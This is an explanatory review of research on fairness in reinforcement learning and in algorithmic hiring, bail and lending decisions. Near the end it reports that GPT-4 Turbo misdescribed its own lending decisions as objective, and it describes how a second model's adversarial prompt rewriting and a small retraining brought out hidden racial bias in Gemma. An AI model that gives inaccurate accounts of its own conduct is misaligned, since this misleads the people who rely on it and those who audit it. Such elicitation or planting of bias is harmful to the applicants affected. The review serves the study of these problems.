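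Gohar and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't need group labels. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) trained a model to limit its worst average error across plausible mixtures of the population. Gohar and colleagues consider long-term fairness without demographic data largely unexplored. Identifying the groups also becomes harder as their number grows. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations. Bisimulator compares every pair of groups, so even the ten-group version its designers tested involved 45 comparisons.

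An agent can also appear to satisfy a fairness constraint when it doesn't, as when selective labels hide a lender's true gap in equal opportunity. ELBERT-PO nearly closed the gap in tests by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, but it left a gap of 0.30 in a similar lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, where it had repayment data only for approved applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated bail decisions using American criminal records. The agent was meant to be equally accurate for African American and Caucasian defendants, but it could observe reoffending only among those it released.

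| Agent | True gap in accuracy | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no fairness goal | 0.09 | 999 |
| ELBERT-PO | 0.12 | 758 |
| FOCOPS, a constrained method | 0.13 | 1,000 |
| SELLF | 0.05 | 991 |

ELBERT-PO was less fair and less successful than the agent that ignored fairness. FOCOPS finished every run with exactly its starting balance, evidently because it jailed everyone.

To keep the true accuracy gap below 5 percentage points, SELLF aims for an estimated gap of at most 2.5 points and leaves the other 2.5 for errors in its predictions of the missing outcomes. The guarantee holds only if everyone the agent might refuse had some chance of acceptance earlier, which importance weighting also requires.

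### A fairness system in use

All the results above come from proofs, existing datasets or simulations, and F-PPO and Bisimulator were tested on versions of the same simulated lender. The clearest case of real-world use is an advertising system at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The US Justice Department had accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing adverts. In a June 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to change its system and pay the maximum legal penalty of $115,054.

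The result was the Variance Reduction System, which Meta (2023) describes as an offline reinforcement learning framework. It adjusts an advert's delivery so that the people who see it resemble the audience eligible to see it. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that Meta tested the system in simulations and live experiments before using it for housing adverts in the United States, where it covers gender and estimated race. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend it to employment and credit. The settlement also brought in an outside reviewer, and the Justice Department said a court would oversee compliance until June 27, 2026.

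Independent researchers then compared 36 pairs of adverts with and without the system. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system generally reduced the mismatch between the eligible audience and the people who saw the advert. Without it, the mismatch by race exceeded 10% in all 18 cases. But the system raised the cost of showing each advert, so the same budget reached fewer people.

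In an invented example, an advert's eligible audience is half group A and half group B. Without the system, its budget buys 700 views in group A and 300 in group B. If the system makes the split even and the budget buys 800 views, group B gets 400, which is 100 more than before. If the budget buys only 560 views, group B gets 280, which is 20 fewer than before. The settlement's targets measure the mismatch between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of views, so both outcomes would satisfy them equally.

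## Are algorithmic decisions freer of bias than human ones?

A biased algorithm may still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made the strongest case for this view in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A recruiter who turns down a Black applicant can usually give an acceptable reason afterwards, and may sincerely believe it. An investigator can't make that recruiter judge the same application afresh with only the race changed, but can run this test on an algorithm thousands of times. The algorithm's developer also has to choose an objective and a set of training data, and can change either one if a test reveals a disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues make their case on the condition that the law requires developers to keep records of these choices and open them to inspection.

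Human decisions also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) cites a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé, and another in which recruiters at elite firms favoured candidates who shared their hobbies, such as squash. An algorithm doesn't get tired, and it can weigh far more information than a recruiter can in half a minute.

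But a consistent system repeats its mistakes for everyone who uses it. Li and colleagues mention a 2023 finding that 60% of Fortune 100 companies worked with a single hiring-technology firm, HireVue. Suppose ten employers each have recruiters who wrongly reject 30% of good candidates, independently of one another. Only about six good candidates in a million will be rejected by all ten. If the employers all switch to one algorithm that wrongly rejects 10%, each makes a third as many mistakes, but 10% of good candidates can't get an interview at any of the ten. The difference is smaller if the recruiters share a prejudice, because they then also tend to reject the same people.

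Critics also worry that after release, people may hesitate to challenge a score that looks objective. An agent that passes an audit may also have a different policy months later, because it keeps learning from its own decisions.

### What a fair comparison needs

To test these claims, researchers have to compare people and algorithms on the same cases. An online lender may refuse fewer minority applicants than a branch simply because better-off people apply online. The comparison also has to allow for differences in information. If a loan officer sees credit scores and the researcher doesn't, a refusal based on a low score can look like prejudice.

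The measure of bias also has to be the same for human and algorithmic decisions, and the choice of measure can decide the result. In an invented example, a branch refuses 20% of group A and 30% of group B, while an algorithm refuses 5% and 10%. The branch has the larger gap in percentage points (10 against 5), but the algorithm has the larger ratio (2 against 1.5).

The hardest requirement is handling missing outcomes, which is known as the selective labels problem. An algorithm may choose people whom the recruiters rejected, and nobody knows how those people would have performed.

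### An agent that explores job applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* comes closest to comparing reinforcement learning with human decision-makers, because one of its algorithms is a contextual bandit. Li and colleagues obtained records of 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without an interview, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

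Li and colleagues trained two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Both learned from the same 2,617 interviewed applicants from before 2018, so they began with the same estimate of each new applicant's chances. The first, a supervised model, picks the people with the highest estimates. The second adds a bonus for unfamiliarity, as in the upper-confidence-bound rule:

score = estimated chance of being hired if interviewed + 1.96 × bonus

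With only one feature x, the bonus would be

|x − average| / √(sum of squared differences from the average in the records)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had attended a community college. The bonus then adds 27 percentage points to the score of an applicant who attended a community college and 1.4 points to the score of anyone else. Both figures halve if there are four times as many interviewees in the same proportions. The real algorithm combines many features, including education, work history, race and gender, so belonging to a small group is only one way to earn a bonus.

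Li and colleagues ran both algorithms on the 39,947 people who applied in 2018 and 2019. The algorithms chose as many interviewees as the recruiters had and retrained after every 100 applicants. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
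| Exploring bandit | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

If 27% of interviews had led to a hire, the company could have made its roughly 230 hires with about 850 interviews instead of 2,275. The supervised model did slightly better than that, but it more than halved the Black and Hispanic share. The bandit more than doubled that share, though nobody had instructed it to increase diversity. Both algorithms had the same history and objective, so the difference comes from exploration.

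### Estimating who would have been hired

Li and colleagues estimated the algorithms' hiring rates in three ways, one of which used only people the recruiters had interviewed, since their outcomes are known. They ranked these people by each algorithm's score and by a model of the recruiters' preferences. Where the supervised ranking and the recruiters' ranking differed on whom to keep, managers had hired 17% to 20% of the people ranked higher by the supervised model and 5% to 8% of those ranked higher by the recruiter model. But the recruiters might have weeded out the worst applicants before the interviews, and this comparison would give them no credit for that.

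The estimates in the table come from importance weighting, which recommenders also use to learn from logs. The method looks at interviewed applicants whom an algorithm would also have chosen, and gives more weight to the types of applicants that recruiters seldom interviewed. The estimates are correct only if recruiters had no unrecorded reason for picking those particular people. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that was not in the data.

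The third method tests this assumption using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the people who got past a strict one should have been more successful afterwards, but they were not. Li and colleagues then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. Managers were more likely to hire those with high scores from either algorithm. Black and Hispanic borderline applicants were more likely than others to have high bandit scores and less likely to have high supervised scores.

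### When "hired" is the reward

All three methods treat being hired as the sign of a good applicant, although hiring is a human judgement. Suppose managers hire 20% of the candidates they interview from group A but 15% of equally able candidates from group B. Both algorithms will learn to rate group B lower, and the bandit may do so sooner because it selects more of them for interviews. Exploration can make up for missing data, but it can't correct a prejudice in the reward, just as more data would not have corrected the use of medical costs as a stand-in for illness.

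Li and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the algorithms improve decisions by the company's own standard. Job performance would be a somewhat better test, although managers' ratings can be biased too. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 people in the training data had ratings. In this small and selective sample, people with high bandit scores tended to perform better, while people the recruiters favoured did not.

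The bandit also never ran live. It could learn from a choice only if the recruiters had interviewed the same person. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. Its estimates for unusual applicants therefore stayed uncertain for longer than a live system's would, which may have increased the number of them it selected.

Exploration also reduced some applicants' chances. Asian applicants' share of interviews fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% under the bandit, partly because the bandit gives little bonus for a feature that most applicants share. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the bandit, the Asian share rose to 63%, the White share fell to 23%, and the Black and Hispanic share was 14%, still higher than under the recruiters. The estimated hiring rate fell only a little. An employer might prefer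 this version because scoring people partly by race invites a discrimination claim. A supervised model with a quota that matched the applicant pool had a hiring rate of only about 10%, probably because it had to fill the quota in every small batch of applicants, regardless of the batch's strength.

Li and colleagues also simulated changes in the applicants. When Black applicants' chances of being hired rose steadily to 100%, the bandit eventually selected almost only Black applicants. When a minority group's chances fell, the bandit selected far fewer of its members. Both responses are correct if the reward is sound. But an audit at the beginning would not have revealed either policy, and the bandit would have reacted the same way if managers had simply become more prejudiced.

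### Judges and bail

American bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges in New York City with a supervised model. New York law requires judges to consider the risk that a defendant won't return to court, so the model predicted that risk from the charge, criminal record and age, but not race. In simulations, releasing defendants with the lowest predicted risk first cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates.

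Nobody knows whether the defendants in jail would have returned to court, so Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges, who receive similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The model can pick ten more people to jail from among the lenient judge's 90. All 90 went free, so the researchers know who missed court and can compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. This method can't show what would happen if the model released someone whom even lenient judges jail. In their simulations, the researchers assume that such people would behave like released defendants with similar records.

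Better predictions did not automatically reduce racial disparities. Black defendants made up about 49% of the cases and 57% of the people whom judges jailed. Without restrictions, the model would have raised their share of those jailed to about 60%. When Kleinberg and colleagues required equal release rates for all races, missed court dates still fell by about 23%. This supports the claim that people can inspect and adjust an algorithm's trade-offs, but someone has to decide to impose the requirement.

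One objection is that judges may know or care about things that the data leave out. Ashesh Rambachan later developed a test for mistakes that such differences can't explain. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. Many judges may still make no such mistakes, so the estimate doesn't justify replacing all of them.

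### Loan officers and mortgage software

American mortgage lenders usually run applications through automated underwriting software from a government-related programme. The software isn't allowed to use race or neighbourhood, and lenders can depart from its recommendation. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential records from 2018 and 2019. In those years, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants.

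The software itself recommended approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were over 40 points lower on average. After accounting for the recommendation, credit score, debts and other recorded risks, Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. A similar study of the early 1990s, by Alicia Munnell and colleagues, had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

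Bhutta and colleagues suspect that even 2 points is too high an estimate of discrimination. The gap was close to zero at the lenders that were least strict with White applicants and larger at stricter ones. They would expect this pattern if, for instance, minority applicants had smaller savings, which the data don't record and only strict lenders worry about.

They count only lenders' unequal treatment of equal applicants as discrimination. Most of the difference in refusals came from recorded risks, which they trace partly to unfair treatment elsewhere, such as in the job market. Race-blind software can stop a loan officer from adding to that disadvantage, but the algorithm here still inherits bias from society, even if it inherits none from the staff, because it refuses applicants over risks that partly result from unfair treatment.

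Evidence on prices is more disputed. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied loans on which government-backed institutions bear most of the default risk, so that lenders have little reason to charge more for it. They found that Latinx and Black borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than others of equal risk, at a cost of over $450 million a year. A 2019 draft had reported that "FinTech" lenders, which rely on online applications and algorithms, discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. The published abstract is less favourable to algorithms:

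| Type of loan | FinTech lenders' racial gap in interest rates |
|---|---|
| Loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | similar to other lenders' |
| Loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, 2009–2015 | smaller |
| Refinancing of such insured loans, 2018–2019 | smaller |

The racial gap in mortgage prices may depend on whether the price includes upfront charges as well as the interest rate. Borrowers can pay an upfront charge, called discount points, to get a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found that differences in points offset the racial gaps in interest rates, and that lenders offered minority and White borrowers the same combinations of points and rates. Borrowers with little cash may have to take the higher rate, so equal terms can still leave one group with larger monthly payments.

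Bhutta and colleagues also criticise a separate estimate by Bartlett and colleagues that minority applicants faced a 7-to-10-point gap in refusals, because it did not account for credit scores. However, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) examined nearly all American mortgage applications with data on creditworthiness. It found disparities in approval and price that were smaller than in the raw figures but still economically meaningful.

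Algorithms may reduce one kind of disparity while slightly increasing another. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical White borrowers, even with the same loan officer, but paid almost the same. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gap in access was smaller and the gap in cost slightly larger. This is a correlation, and lenders that adopt the software may differ in other ways. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that unexplained refusals were less common at FinTech lenders.

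### Language models as underwriters

The algorithms in these mortgage studies had a narrow task, whereas Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested eight general-purpose language models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took real loan applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked each model for an approval decision and an interest rate. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get the same rate.

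Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, their main model, had a racial gap in loan approvals of 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 points for those with low scores. Disparities also appeared when the only sign of race in an application was a name or city. When the researchers asked the model whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, it responded that it relied on objective criteria.

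The study includes a rare direct comparison with human lenders, using loans they had already approved. After accounting for credit risk, there was no racial gap in the rates real lenders charged. The model's suggested rates had no gap either, as long as the prompt left out race. When the prompt included it, the model suggested substantially higher rates for Black borrowers, even though they fell behind on payments no more often than white borrowers. Real lenders work under strict laws and with specialised software, so the comparison is with a regulated industry rather than unaided human judgement. Bowen and colleagues also don't expect lenders to use an unmodified chatbot for underwriting.

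A simple instruction to use no bias eliminated the approval gap and cut the average gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. A bank could not expect the same instruction to do as much for its staff, so this result supports the argument that algorithms are easier to test and correct than people.

Inspecting what goes on inside a language model is much harder. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or White Americans. The decisions showed no racial gap. But the model's internal numbers for the two groups grew further apart through almost all of its layers. Tripathy and Buckmann then altered those numbers in one layer at a time:

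new state = old state ± α × (average state for Black names − average state for White names)

Adding this difference pushes an application towards the Black average, and subtracting it pushes the application towards the White average. At some layers, pushing approved White applications towards the Black average turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Pushing Black applications towards the White average had much less effect. In another model, Qwen 2.5, the asymmetry was reversed. An outside auditor who saw only the fair decisions would see no sign of either pattern.

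The multiplier α ranged from 5 to 40, so these changes were far larger than the average effect of a name. The experiment therefore suggests that a later change could bring out the bias, but it doesn't show that Gemma treats ordinary applicants unfairly. Tripathy and Buckmann found two such changes. A second language model, which they had not asked for biased results, gradually rewrote the prompt until Gemma disadvantaged Black names. Retraining fewer than 6,000 adjustable numbers in a single layer also produced consistent bias. A standard tool for finding meaningful features inside a network could not identify which ones carried the racial difference, so someone who can read every number in the model may still be unable to find the bias.

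Neither study trained a model by reinforcement learning on lending outcomes, and both looked at one application at a time. In the hiring game, where models made a series of choices and saw the results, the models sorted groups into separate jobs more than people did.

### When people decide with an algorithm's advice

Li and colleagues note that algorithms rarely make the final hiring decision. Similarly, bail judges often override the risk assessments they receive. An algorithm's effect therefore depends partly on how people use it, and even one that treats groups alike can lead to less equal treatment.

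*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a study in which judges read invented cases that included the defendant's social background. Some of the judges also saw an estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending.

| Defendant | Chance of incarceration without a risk estimate | With a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

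Judges were 13.7 percentage points harsher on affluent defendants without the estimate, but 16.8 points harsher on poor defendants with it. They may have read the estimate as a reason for leniency toward affluent defendants and caution toward poor ones. These decisions were hypothetical, but real bail decisions show a related pattern. Where judges received recommendations for only some cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 50% more common in borderline cases. Such recommendations also widened the gap in leniency between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores, because judges differed in how far they followed the advice.

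Judges probably follow such advice partly because it protects their reputation if a released defendant commits a violent crime. This fits the worry that an algorithm's authority discourages people from challenging it. Advice can also mislead experts who would otherwise have been right. In an example from the checklist, software for distinguishing types of liver cancer made pathologists more accurate when its prediction was correct and less accurate when it was wrong.

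Letting people overrule the algorithm more freely isn't a dependable solution either. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues, which found that companies got worse hires when managers made exceptions to an algorithm's suggestions. Reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes only if they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks and their own prejudices don't determine when they intervene.

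### Different systems, different biases

The clearest advantage of supervised models over people is lower statistical error. In both the bail and the hiring studies, they predicted the recorded outcome better than experienced professionals did. But more accurate selection made the hiring company's interviews less diverse, and would have slightly increased the Black share of people in jail. Group disparities depend on whether the designers add a constraint or exploration, and on whether past inequality has already shaped the outcome that the model predicts.

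Agents that explore have a further advantage when past decision-makers left too little evidence about a group. A supervised model can share the recruiters' gaps in knowledge about that group even when it predicts better than they do, whereas a bandit can improve its later choices by selecting members of the group and observing the results. Neither has an advantage when a prejudiced person supplies the reward. A single agent used by many employers can also spread its mistakes further than any one manager could.

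The case that algorithms are less biased than people is weakest for general-purpose language models. In the mortgage experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's decisions varied with race where real lenders' decisions did not, although a short instruction largely corrected this. The strongest result in favour of learning from reward comes from the hiring bandit, which was tested on replayed records. Li and colleagues found no report of a company using such an algorithm to hire.
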